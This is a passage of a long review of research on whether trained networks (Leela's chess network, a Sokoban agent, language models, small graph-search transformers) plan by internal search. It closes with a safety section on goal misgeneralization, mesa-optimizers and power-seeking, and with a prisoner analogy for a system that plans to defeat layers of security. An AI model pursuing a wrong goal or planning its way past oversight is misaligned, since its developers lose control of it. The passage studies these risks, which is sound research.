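Using the earlier study's selection rules, they found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 that the network solved. Nearly half of the forgotten puzzles ended in checkmate, and about half of those needed only two moves by the player. The look-ahead seemed to work as usual in the forgotten puzzles. Patching and ablation gave the same pattern as in solved puzzles, and a probe could read the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles.

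The correct line involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of forgotten puzzles, and the network mostly played a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues found that the last layers increasingly favour moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats. To test whether this preference caused the failures, they adjusted the activations near the end of the network so that reducing threats counted for less. The network then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

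This is good evidence that a preference for safe play contributes to the mistakes, but it is less certain that the network had worked out and then rejected the solution to every recovered puzzle. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same adjustment also solved 34.4% of those that no layer had solved before, so part of the gain may come from bolder play in positions where it works. More direct evidence comes from puzzles in which look-ahead was detectable and the right move still ranked first just before the last layer. Cutting the one connection from the third move's square to the first move's square displaced the right move from first place in 29.9% of them.

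The tree search that produces Leela's training targets gave the correct move 93.1% of its visits on average when the researchers ran it, so the training objective did not cause these errors. The final layer also improves play overall, adding about 600 rating points in a tournament between versions that stopped at different layers. A preference for safety evidently helps the network in most games but fails in rare positions that reward a sacrifice.

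The network has a second output that predicts who will win, and this output could have corrected most of these mistakes. When the researchers gave the network the position after the correct move and the position after the move it had preferred, it rated the first position higher in 97.0% of forgotten puzzles. In a single pass, the network either doesn't make this comparison or doesn't use it to choose a move, so it fails the fourth test in these positions. The full engine does make such comparisons, and with enough search it solves the forgotten puzzles.

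### Strong chess without search at play time

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained a transformer to reproduce the evaluations of Stockfish and let it play without any search program. The transformer is about as strong as the Leela network and has a similar design. An earlier title for the work described its chess as "grandmaster-level", a claim that *Skepticism About DeepMind’s “Grandmaster-Level” Chess Without Search* disputes. The network's rating depended on whether it faced people or other programs, perhaps partly because it makes occasional tactical mistakes, which programs could punish more severely than people do.

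The result shows how much of a search program's skill a network can learn through training. It leaves open whether the network itself searches, because "without search" refers only to the program around it. Jenner and colleagues point out that a network so similar to Leela's may have learned look-ahead too. Occasional tactical blunders would fit a network that recognises good moves, but also one that looks a few moves ahead and sometimes overrides what it finds.

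### How the networks compare with people

The Sokoban network and people both take extra time before committing themselves. In the maze experiment by Jensen and colleagues, people thought longest before the first move of a trip, which is also when the network tends to walk in circles. Leela's network can't take extra time because it performs the same amount of computation for every position. Only the complete engine, with its tree search, can use additional time as chess players do. In four-in-a-row, people took longer when a search model built a larger tree, but the time the Sokoban network needed did not follow how much A* had to search.

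Search depth is harder to compare. Leela's limit of about seven moves, counting both players, is close to the four to six that van Opheusden and colleagues estimated for people playing four-in-a-row, but the human figure comes from a model fitted to players' choices and Leela's comes from its activations. The Sokoban network's 50 steps are single pushes in a puzzle without an opponent. Many of them continue in a straight line, and a person picturing a box going down a corridor would probably count that as one step.

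Both networks do something like pruning. The Sokoban network abandons routes that run into walls, which usually does no harm. Leela's forgotten puzzles are more like the human error of neglecting gains that follow a large loss, since most of their solutions begin by giving up material. The human data could not show whether people had looked past the loss, but researchers could check this in Leela, and they found the later moves represented inside the network.

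Leela probably relies heavily on recognition, as strong human players seem to. But in its forgotten puzzles, a move that depends on look-ahead appears in the middle layers, and a general preference for safe positions overrides it at the end. This is the reverse of the order in dual-process theories, in which slow thought corrects a quick answer.

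## What has been found in language models

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, running the text so far through its layers once for each token. It could therefore search in its activations during a single pass, or in the text, by writing out options and their consequences before it answers. Reasoning models, which developers train to write long working notes before they answer, produce text that often looks like search. It is harder to find out what happens within a pass and whether the notes determine the answer.

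### A rhyme chosen in advance

The best-known evidence of planning within a pass comes from poetry. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, writes rhyming couplets. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It represented "rabbit" before it wrote the first word of the second line, rather than looking for a rhyme only when it reached the end.

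To see this, the researchers trained a more readable network to stand in for parts of the model. This network breaks the model's activity into features, many of which respond to a recognisable concept, such as a word. At the line break after "grab it", features for the rhyme activated features for both "rabbit" and "habit". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line leading to "habit" instead, with different words in the middle. They also injected "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. For example, a line about moonlight on a peaceful night became one about the path of a lone white rabbit.

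These changes show that the model uses the planned word to compose the line. But the researchers found planned words in only about half the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because their features missed some plans. Their method gives them a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Planning in open models

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, say that a model plans within its activations only if it does both forward and backward planning. In forward planning, a representation of a later word causes the model to write that word. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to write earlier words that prepare for it. A model might represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "The capital of Texas", but this alone isn't backward planning, because the next word would be "is" anyway.

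Researchers tested five models from the Qwen-3 family, with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, on short prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The next word should be "an", but only because "accountant" comes after it. The largest model wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it, and the two smallest always wrote "a". On a similar task, models with fewer than 14 billion weights could work out a number but still wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog". Switching off the features for "accountant" made "an" less likely. Multiplying the features' activity by five made "an" much more likely, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion weights, which usually failed.

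The same models showed little planning in couplets. The largest found a proper rhyme about 60% of the time. When the researchers replaced the rhyme sound at the end of the first line with another, it ended the second line on the new sound about 40% of the time, which is forward planning. To test for backward planning, they removed the last word from these new second lines and checked whether the remaining words led to the new rhyme more easily than those of the original second lines did. They found no clear difference. The models apparently wrote most of the line without preparing for the rhyme, then retrieved the sound from the first line near the end. A few features did prepare for short phrases, such as "in the night".

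Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary training does little to reward planning backwards. During training, the model always continues from the correct text, so a model that fails to prepare for "accountant" by predicting "an" is given the "an" anyway. Reinforcement learning on a model's own output may reward planning more, because a poor early word stays in the text.

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) reports that a probe could read the coming rhyme at the line break in the largest models of three families, but that almost none of the models used this information there. To test whether a model used it, Ma and Rui took pairs of prompts whose first lines ended in different words, such as "dark" and "night". They copied the activations at one position from one prompt into the other and counted how often the second line switched to the new rhyme.

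| Model | Switched after patching the last word of the first line | Switched after patching the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3, 27 billion weights | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1, 70 billion | 75% | 2% |

In 13 of the 14 models tested, patching the line break changed the rhyme in at most 7% of cases. These models instead took the rhyme from the rhyme word itself when generating the next rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, the exception, five attention heads about halfway through the network copied the rhyme to the line break, and later layers read it from there. Each percentage rests on only five pairs of prompts with 20 completions each, but the gap between Gemma-3-27B and the other models is too wide to be explained by the small sample. Size doesn't explain the gap either, since the Llama model is more than twice as large as Gemma-3-27B. A study that used only probes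 would have counted many of these models as planners.

None of these experiments included the strongest models of late 2026. Both kinds of planning improved with size in the Qwen family, so larger models may well plan further ahead.

### Why one planned word is not a comparison

A model that selects "rabbit" and writes towards it has a goal, but it may not have compared that word with other options. Explicit search would require it to represent both "rabbit" and "habit", predict the line that each would lead to, score the two lines and keep the better one. Lindsey and colleagues found both words active together, and the model used "habit" when they suppressed "rabbit", so there were two candidates. They did not report a predicted line or a score for either. Both words rhyme with "grab it", and a carrot suggests a rabbit, so learned associations could have favoured "rabbit" without the model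 predicting either line.

Wentworth's definition of search fits the result better than Vendrov's. If someone injects "green", the model has a new goal and finds a sentence that reaches it, as Wentworth requires, at least for goals of this narrow type. Vendrov's definition depends on how many sentences the model evaluated along the way, and nothing in the experiment suggests it evaluated more than one.

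*Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (Cui and Ye, 2026) provides the closest evidence that a language model weighs several options. Cui and Ye studied a model that reasons over several steps in its activations instead of writing its reasoning down. At each step, they decoded the probability it gave each answer to a multiple-choice question. The model usually spread its probability over several answers, moved towards one, then either stayed with it or switched. It switched in 32% of cases, mostly away from the wrong answer closest in meaning to the right one, and accuracy was 34% higher in these cases than in the rest. When Cui and Ye replaced the wrong answers with implausible ones, the period in which the model spread its probability over several answers became 54% shorter.

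This model has several candidates, and something like a score for each that determines its choice. But the candidates came from the question, and a model can become more or less confident in an answer without predicting what would follow from it. The leading option can also change in a simple evidence-accumulation model as evidence builds up. Most language models don't deliberate in this way before each token, so the result may not apply to them.

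### Transformers trained to search graphs

Researchers can study search more directly by training small transformers on problems that need it. A common choice is finding a path through a graph, a set of points (nodes) joined by links. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a six-layer transformer on 150,000 trees of 16 nodes each. The network received a shuffled list of a tree's links, the root as its starting node, and a goal, and had to write out the path. It solved 99.7% of new trees.

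The network works backwards from the goal. Suppose A leads to B and C, C leads to F and G, and the goal is G. The first layer stores, with each node, the node that leads to it. The second layer starts from G and finds C, and the third starts from C and finds A. The network can then output C as the first step from A. With six layers, it can trace back five links. For longer paths, it also traces back from several other nodes at the same time and joins the pieces. If that is not enough, it uses a rule of thumb that checks whether the next nodes are dead ends.

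To confirm this, Brinkmann and colleagues swapped an attention head's output between two trees that had the same node at the relevant distance above the goal. If the head passes on only that node, the swap should make no difference. It made almost none for paths of up to five links.

This network uses the links it receives as a model and finds a path to whatever goal it is given, but it barely searches by the four tests. Each node in a tree has only one parent, so tracing the path up from the goal involves no choices.

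In most other graphs, several links can lead to the same node, and a path can run into a dead end from either direction. Saparov and colleagues trained small transformers on such graphs in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) and found that they work on all nodes at once. For every node, the network stores a set of nodes reachable from that node, and each layer merges these sets. If node 3 is reachable from node 1 and node 5 from node 3, the next layer records that node 5 is reachable from node 1. The distance covered can double with each layer, whereas Brinkmann's network climbs one link at a time.

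This may be the clearest case of explicit search that gradient descent has produced inside a transformer. The network computes where each possible next step leads and outputs one that leads to the goal. It scores each step only as yes or no and computes everything in parallel, but the definition of explicit search allows both.

The network learned this only from carefully chosen examples. In randomly generated graphs, the goal is usually one or two steps away, and a network trained on them failed when the goal was farther. One trained on an even mix of distances was almost perfect. A network trained on distances of up to 12 steps also solved problems of 13 and 14 steps, but nothing longer. Larger graphs were harder to learn, and adding weights did not solve the problem. Letting the network write out its steps made the task easier, but large graphs were still difficult.

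A network can also tell whether a path exists in some graphs without searching for one. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) reports near-perfect accuracy on grids but poor generalisation on sets of separate chains. A network can place the nodes of a grid in a simple internal space and judge from their positions whether they are connected, so success on a grid is weaker evidence of search.

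### What the layers allow and what training finds

Ma and Sojoudi's *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (November 2026) proves that gradient descent can teach a transformer depth-first search. This method moves to an unvisited neighbouring node, or goes back a step when there is none. The transformer writes each move as a token, so its text records where it has been. An earlier proof, in *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025), covered only trees.

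A transformer with two layers can search a graph depth-first. In the second layer, one attention head gives a high score to every neighbour of the current node and cancels it for nodes already in the text. Another head gives a lower score to the node from which the search first reached the current one. If the two scores are 2 and 1, an unvisited neighbour gets 2, the node to backtrack to gets 1, and any other visited neighbour gets 0. The transformer therefore moves to an unvisited neighbour whenever there is one and backtracks otherwise. A single layer can also do this, but on graphs with many links its size must grow with the square of the number of nodes, N, while the size of a two-layer transformer only needs to grow as N log N.

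Depth-first search tries branches without asking which is more promising. Additional layers allow the transformer to check before it moves. With k layers, where k is at least 3, it can look ahead

L = 1 + 2^(k−3)

steps. That is 2 steps with three layers, 3 with four, 9 with six and 129 with ten. If the goal lies within L steps by way of an unvisited neighbour, the transformer goes to such a neighbour, and otherwise it continues with ordinary depth-first search. This procedure passes all four tests, again with a yes-or-no score.

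The proof that training works covers only the two-layer transformer, with the first layer fixed in advance and the training examples arranged for the purpose. Once trained, this transformer handles any graph of the same size, including graphs that were not in its training data. The formula for look-ahead describes what the layers can do with weights set by hand, and Ma and Sojoudi have not proved that training would find those weights.

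Experiments suggest that this difference is large. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) used star-shaped graphs, in which several chains of equal length lead out from a centre. Given a target at the end of one chain, the model has to name the first node on that chain. They trained each model on one chain length at a time and gave it no help with the steps in between. A small transformer learned to handle three steps in a single pass. GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five after further training, and GPT-5.4 reached seven with a few examples in its prompt. These figures are generous, because a length counted if the model did detectably better than guessing.

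Qwen3-32B has 64 layers, which by Ma and Sojoudi's formula would be enough to look further ahead than any graph it could hold would require. The models trained on five-step problems solved problems of up to eight steps, but those trained directly on six, seven or eight steps never did better than chance. A procedure that handles only five steps gets no credit on a six-step problem, so gradient descent has no partial success to build on. Hubinger and colleagues expected this obstacle. Saparov's networks may have avoided it because their training mixed short problems with long ones.

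The limit disappeared when models wrote out their search as text. Xu and colleagues trained models to write the steps back from the target, and after only 20 training updates the models solved 20-step problems, the longest tested.

### Search trees in written reasoning

A language model's reasoning text records which moves it considered, a record that researchers can't get from people. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had 27 language models play one another at four-in-a-row, on the same board that van Opheusden and colleagues used with people. For the 14 models whose full reasoning was available, the researchers used another language model to turn 9,696 passages into search trees. If a passage mentions two moves and two replies to one of them, the tree has two branches, and one of those splits in two.

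Models that wrote larger trees won more often. The number of first moves they considered mattered, but depth made no detectable difference once the researchers accounted for that number. The longest line in a passage averaged 1.78 moves, counting both players' moves. The estimate for people is four to six, but it comes from a fitted model rather than a record of their thinking.

Chen and colleagues then asked whether the models use the later moves they write about when choosing a move. Suppose a model writes about two possible moves. The first makes three in a row and looks worth 5, but the model also mentions a reply that would leave the player with only 1. The second looks worth 3, and the best reply leaves 2. A player who uses the whole tree would choose the second move, while a short-sighted player would choose the first.

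The short-sighted rule predicted moves better for every model Chen and colleagues fitted. When the two rules disagreed and one was right, the short-sighted rule was right 1,236 times and the full-tree rule 512 times. A rule that ignored the written tree and scored every legal move did worse than both, so the list of first moves does matter. Both tree rules assume that a model judges later positions by the same patterns as immediate ones, and the full-tree rule would fit badly if that were wrong. But Chen and colleagues also removed selected paragraphs from the reasoning, and the results again indicated that the choice depended mainly on the immediate moves.

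These passages therefore contain candidate moves and predicted outcomes, but the choice mostly follows a score for the position one move ahead. The chess network Leela did something similar within a single forward pass when it found a winning line but played a safer move. In this respect, language models are more like beginners, who also seem to look one move ahead, than practised players, whose moves fit a deeper search.

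### Written reasoning and deliberate thought

Reasoning text has much in common with slow thinking in people. Both proceed in steps, use earlier results in later ones and can go on longer when a problem is hard, but neither has to be search. A reader of Anthropic's post *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* compared the rhyming result with an example in which Claude starts from the answer to a calculation and works out steps that lead to it. The written steps would then come from the answer, like the arguments people in the card puzzle give for choices they have already made.

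A model's reports of its own thinking can be wrong, as people's can. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 using one pathway that estimated the sum at about 92 and another that computed its last digit, 5. When asked how it got 95, the model instead described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Like Klein's fire commanders, it was explaining itself after the fact, so this doesn't show that reasoning written before an answer is equally unreliable.

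The text a model writes before its answer also plays a more direct role in its reasoning than spoken commentary does in a person's. The model reads the text again for every later token, so it serves as working memory, while a person's words may be only a by-product of thinking. Researchers can also test the text's effect by deleting a paragraph and seeing what changes, which they can't do with a chess player's thoughts.

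### Reasoning models and people learning the same games

*Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared eight reasoning models with 32 people who had learned simple video games inside a brain scanner. The games showed coloured squares on a grid, and players had to discover the rules by trial and error. The models received the same information as text.

People and language models needed similar numbers of steps to win a level for the first time. Two networks trained by reinforcement learning, one with a built-in tree search, needed far more. The language models solved between 11% and 65% of levels, compared with 75% for people under slightly different rules.

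After the first win on a level, people needed a median of 32 steps for each further win, while the models needed 45 to 88. Some models repeated their first winning route exactly, even when their own reasoning had described a shorter one. This resembles a habit, although the model had taken the route only once before. The problem was rarer in larger Qwen models and hardly occurred in the DeepSeek models.

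Botos and colleagues showed seven of the models the situations people had faced and used the models' activations to predict those people's brain scans. The best predictions correlated with activity in visual areas at about 0.07 to 0.10, compared with less than 0.015 for the networks trained by reinforcement learning. These correlations are low, but similar to those in studies of people listening to stories.

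Botos and colleagues conclude that the match between reasoning models' activations and brain activity reflects how the models represent the current state of the game, not how they plan. They took the activations before the model had written any reasoning or chosen a move. Removing most of the game's history hardly affected the predictions of brain activity, and neither did telling the model more about how such games work. The model that best predicted brain activity was not the best player.

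*Brain alignment of reasoning and action representations from vision-language and action models* (2026) comes a little closer to planning. It uses brain scans of people playing Atari-style games to compare prompts about reasoning with prompts about action. In models specialised for action, the action prompts contributed most of the distinctive match with the brain, especially in frontal and motor areas. This comparison can't show that a model searches either, because a prompt about reasoning may change only what the model represents about the game.

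### Tables of shallow circuits

Some writers on AI safety argued in 2026 that language models hardly search at all. They compared a model to an enormous lookup table whose entries are small circuits. On this view, each circuit can do only a few steps of computation in a row, and training selects circuits that can use one another's output. A quick, highly parallel process then picks the circuits that suit the text so far. This would explain why a model stuck on a problem often tries one strategy after another without learning much from its failures.

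Critics replied that people also rely on shallow heuristics and have a limited short-term memory, and that many simple mechanisms together can produce a quite different kind of thinking. They also disputed the claim that a model can pass only a single token, perhaps ten bits of information, from one step to the next. Attention also gives later passes access to the activations that earlier layers produced for all the previous text. Proponents of the argument admit that long written reasoning complicates their account, because it allows far more steps in a row.

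*The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* instead proposes that a model succeeds at a task only if its training data contained sufficiently similar tasks. On this theory, a model should be much better at chess than at chess with slightly altered rules, while a person's play should suffer less from the change. The model could still succeed at a rare task if it can split the task into common ones.

The graph experiments are evidence that the networks don't use a literal lookup table. Brinkmann's network saw a small fraction of the possible trees and solved nearly all the others, and training on five-step problems was enough to solve eight-step ones. The networks learned short procedures that work on new cases. A shallow circuit can be such a procedure, so the experiments are consistent with the picture of many small circuits. Hanna and Ameisen's results give that picture some support, since the models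 that prepared for "accountant" did not prepare for a rhyme. These results suggest that models learn to plan one type of task at a time, starting with those that are common in training and easy to learn.

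## Whether it matters for safety that a planner searches

Researchers who look inside trained networks have found parts of explicit search more often than the whole process. Some writers on AI safety think it matters whether a system searches, because one that searches for ways to reach its own goal could be both more dangerous and easier to correct than one that relies on learned responses. Others expect much the same harm from either kind of system, and both sides cite humans as evidence.

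### Why search could make a wrong goal worse

In a new situation, a trained system may become clumsy, or it may stay skilful but pursue something its makers did not want. Researchers call the second failure goal misgeneralization. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives a reason to worry about it in planners. Suppose one part of a planner predicts the results of its actions and another part scores those results. Better predictions usually make the planner more reliable, but if the scores are systematically wrong, better predictions make it more competent at reaching the wrong result.

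Gillen argues in *Jeremy Gillen's Shortform* that a system can overcome new obstacles only if it has a model of why actions lead to outcomes and chooses actions for the sake of those outcomes. A system with useful superhuman abilities would then have to be goal-directed. His argument supports the need for prediction more than for search, since an agent that plans by inference would meet Gillen's condition without comparing whole plans.

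In a footnote to *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, Vendrov suspects that a system that searches is more brittle, and more likely to fail catastrophically in new situations, than an equally capable one that controls its actions directly. He says it is unclear how true this is, and thinks either kind could be lethal if capable enough.

A calculation shows one way he could be right. Suppose one plan in a thousand gets the top score only because of a scoring error. A planner that considers three plans will come across one of these in about 0.3% of its decisions, and a planner that considers a thousand will in about 63%. But this assumes both draw their plans at random. A planner whose habits keep suggesting the same bad plan could fail just as often after considering very few plans.

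An amortized system's learned function constrains what it does in new situations, but that doesn't guarantee safety. In the discussion of "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation", its author, Beren, accepted that an amortized policy can look like a direct optimizer during training and then depart arbitrarily far from the objective in other situations.

### Barnett's argument that search is not necessary

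In *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?*, Barnett argued that researchers should worry about "malign generalization" instead of mesa-optimizers. Malign generalization is when a system trained for one objective does something else in use, with results so bad that its makers would rather it had failed completely. It seemed to Barnett that people do too little explicit search to be mesa-optimizers, yet they are dangerous, so a system can generalise harmfully without being a mesa-optimizer.

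He also described an artificial agent in a maze with keys and chests. The agent earns reward by opening chests, each of which requires a key. If keys are scarce during training, heading for the nearest key is a good way to earn reward, and a simple feedforward network can learn to do it. The agent moves towards a key when one is in sight and otherwise follows the wall. It is only applying a rule, though an observer might think that it values keys and searches for ways to collect them. In a maze with many keys and few chests, the same rule would make it keep collecting keys it doesn't need.

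Barnett gave a second example in a follow-up, *Malign generalization without internal search*. A lunar lander trains in a world where every landing pad is red, and it learns to fire its thrusters according to where the red ground is. If the real pads are blue and a crater is red, it lands competently in the crater. He then imagined a far more capable agent with the same structure, a long list of situations with a routine for each. Some routines might search, for instance for the fastest way to Paris. But the fault would be in the list that determines which routine runs, so an inspector who looked for a faulty objective inside the search would miss it.

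### People who do plan towards a goal

Wei Dai, a reader of the first essay, replied that the September 11 attackers must have searched for plans that scored well on an objective, and asked for examples of highly dangerous people who had not done so. Barnett agreed that terrorist organisations may deliberate in this way, but said he had meant more typical behaviour, such as walking around, looking for food or doing a job. That answer weakens his argument considerably, because typical behaviour is not what makes people most dangerous.

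Another participant compared three prisoners. Alice thinks only about escape. Carol would walk out through an open door but never plans to leave. Bob lives like Carol for 23 hours a day and spends the other hour studying the guards and planning his escape. If the prison has five independent layers of security and each fails 10% of the time, Carol's chance of finding them all open is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. Bob, like Alice, will look for a way to make all five fail at once. On this view, a system can be dangerous even if only a small part of its behaviour comes from explicit optimization for a wrong goal.

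More human thinking also counts as search under the four tests than it did for Barnett, since someone who predicts and scores three options before choosing passes them. His premise that people are not mesa-optimizers therefore depends mostly on how strictly one reads "explicit".

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, agreed with Barnett that the definition was too narrow. He worried about any system whose abilities carry over to new situations while its apparent goal does not, whether or not it contains a search algorithm and an explicit objective. He wanted researchers to test their safety proposals on these broader systems. A tool that finds the objective inside a pure optimizer might not work on Bob. A co-author of *Risks from Learned Optimization* largely accepted this. He was happy to drop the claim that dangerous agents are optimizers, but he still held that an agent's goals can differ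 from the objective used to select it.

Hubinger conceded less, agreeing only that simple agents like the lander can fail even if they don't search. He thought, though he was quite uncertain, that abilities robust enough to pose a serious risk would still need optimization. He regarded Barnett's more capable agent as an optimizer whose objective depends on the situation, and expected inspectors to understand a fixed list of such objectives fairly easily. He was more concerned about a system whose objective and optimization keep changing each other, which seemed to him to happen in people.

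Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, take a position between Barnett's and Hubinger's. They argue that training selects useful heuristics and that seeking power is useful for many goals, so an AI system guided only by heuristics might still seek power. They add that many people would plausibly take control of humanity if they could do so securely, perhaps because they have learned that power tends to help them. But they think a system without general planning may be less prone to extreme behaviour, which would make it worth trying to build AI that follows heuristics instead of planning. Nobody has yet tested this in complex environments.

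### Wrong goals in trained networks

Barnett's key-collecting agent was a thought experiment, but researchers have since produced the same kind of failure. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) demonstrated it in simple video games. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues then measured how much training it takes to prevent this failure. They trained feedforward networks in three kinds of maze. In one, the mouse's reward was a piece of cheese, nearly always in the top left corner. In another, most training mazes had three keys and ten chests, while the test mazes had ten keys and three chests.

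With ordinary training, the networks kept their skill but pursued the wrong goal, such as the corner instead of the cheese. In both of these mazes, this happened unless at least about 10% of the training levels separated the two goals. When such levels are rare, pursuing the wrong goal barely lowers the average score, which provides little signal to correct it. For example, if the best possible score on a level is 1 and the cheese is away from the corner in only 1% of levels, a mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average.

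Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried training methods that concentrate on levels with high regret:

regret = best possible score − the agent's score

If a mouse could have scored 0.9 by finding the cheese but scored 0 because it went to the corner, its regret is 0.9. The method will then select that maze more often. When the cheese was outside the corner in 1% of levels, every version of the method taught the mouse to go for the cheese. The strongest version worked in all three environments even when only one level in 100,000 distinguished the two goals, but it calculated the best possible score exactly, which is seldom possible in practice. When one version had to estimate that score, it did worse than ordinary training in the maze with keys.

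These experiments support Barnett's narrower claim, since nobody built search into the networks and they still pursued wrong goals competently. They don't prove that the networks did no search, because the researchers tested only behaviour. The mazes were also small, so the experiments don't test Hubinger's claim about serious risks. The remedy is the same whether the network searches for keys or follows a rule, because training on levels where the right and wrong goals require different actions penalises the wrong goal in both cases.

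### Replacing the goal of a search

If a system does search, its developers might be able to correct it directly. Wentworth proposed this in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, under the slogan "Just Retarget the Search". It has three steps:

1. Find the system's internal concept for whatever its developers want it to aim at, such as the user's intentions.
2. Find the search process, which must be able to accept different goals.
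3. Set the search process to aim at that concept.

This would remove any gap between the goal developers trained for and the goal the system acquired. Developers would still have to choose a good goal. Wentworth did not think the method was robust enough to try on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. He also suggested that a system without a redirectable search process might be less dangerous.

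Shah doubted that the systems that matter will contain such a process. A model that can perform 10¹⁵ operations can't examine 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might consider ten plans, or even a million, but most of the work would go into deciding which plans to consider, and changing the goal used in the final comparison would not change how the model chose them. Wentworth replied, much as he had to Vendrov, that the guides an efficient search relies on often work for many goals.

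They also disagreed about whether someone with complete knowledge of an adult's brain and the ability to edit it could redirect that person's search. Shah expected not, but Wentworth thought it would be possible because people already take on very different tasks. He mentioned a colleague who had to find housing for 13 people at two days' notice and, at another time, ship books abroad by Christmas. But he thought most people seldom use this ability and act mostly on stored answers, so a person with a fixed search target would be single-minded and quite unlike a normal human. Shah came to accept that redirecting the search could work in a system that calls the same search routine for each subproblem, if developers replaced only the outermost goal. He still expected real systems to be more specialised, with search in a minor role.

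Another reader used the chess engine Stockfish to show how specialised guides could make a search less effective when its goal changes. Stockfish's search could in principle aim for the largest possible number of pawns, but its rules for judging positions and its tables of solved endgames are built for winning, so most of what makes it strong would be useless for the new goal.

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) identified 11 channels in a maze-solving network that track the position of the cheese. The researchers edited these channels to indicate another square and measured how likely the network was to follow the path there. In 13 × 13 mazes, the average probability was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Moving the cheese itself worked better, so they must have missed some of the mechanisms that steer the network. The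 experiment did not establish that the network searches, so developers may be able to partly redirect a system without finding any search process.

A goal may also be stored in several places. *Editing the Goal* (2026) describes a way to check for this in a robot-control model. The experimenters leave the written instruction unchanged and change the model's internal activity for the goal word. They then also change the activity for the rest of the instruction and the camera images, to see whether those carry the goal too.

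In *The Plan*, at the end of 2025, Wentworth still meant to redirect the search, but the theory he needed to find the right concepts was incomplete. A commenter objected that concepts such as love and humour may depend on how human minds work, so an AI system might have no natural equivalent to aim at. *The pointer resolution problem* similarly warns that the relevant concepts could exist inside a system but be very fuzzy.

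### What each view of human thinking would mean for an AI system

An AI system could fit any of the main accounts of human planning. The table lists the expected consequences of each, most of which are inferences.

| If the system works by | An inspector should look for | After its goal changes | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | Candidate plans, predicted outcomes and what raises their scores | It makes new plans at once | Skilful pursuit of a wrong goal, or a plan that exploits an error in the scores |
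| Stored responses | The cues that trigger each response, and what went with them in training | It carries on as before until it retrains | Following a cue that has lost its meaning, or getting stuck at a new obstacle |
| A mixture | All of these, and what decides when the system searches | It adapts in some situations but not in others | Old values or responses that override a good plan |

For tree search, the best support comes from systems whose designers built the search in. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) discusses planning agents that propose targets for themselves and can favour ones they can't reach. A better evaluator rejects more of these unreachable targets, so an inspector should examine the proposals as well as the scores. The Sokoban network, which learned to plan, resembles these systems, but researchers have changed only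 its routes, not its final goal.

A system that acts from stored responses may have no goal for an inspector to find. In that case, testing it in situations that separate the intended goal from its likely substitutes, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues did, would reveal more than looking inside it for an objective. Some people have shown the failure expected of such a system. After practising a response for days, they still gave it when they had to hurry, even though they knew it was now wrong.

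An agent that mixes search with stored values is the hardest to correct. Suppose an agent that learned to value keys receives a new goal, under which opening a chest scores 1 and picking up a key scores 0. It searches two steps ahead and relies on its old stored values for everything beyond, as in plan-until-habit. The agent is carrying a key and can take one of two routes. The first reaches a chest within two steps and leads nowhere useful afterwards, so its total is 1 + 0 = 1. The second reaches no chest but ends near four keys, whose stored values still total 4, so its total is 0 + 4 = 4. The agent goes for the keys, even though its developers correctly replaced the goal its search uses.

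Nobody has reported this exact failure, but something similar happens in the chess network Leela, where a general preference for safe play sometimes overrides a winning line the network has already found. After changing the goal of such a system, developers would therefore need to test it on problems that extend beyond its search depth and when it has little time to compute. They would also need to observe it for long enough to see it plan, since Bob would have looked like Carol at almost any hour of the day.
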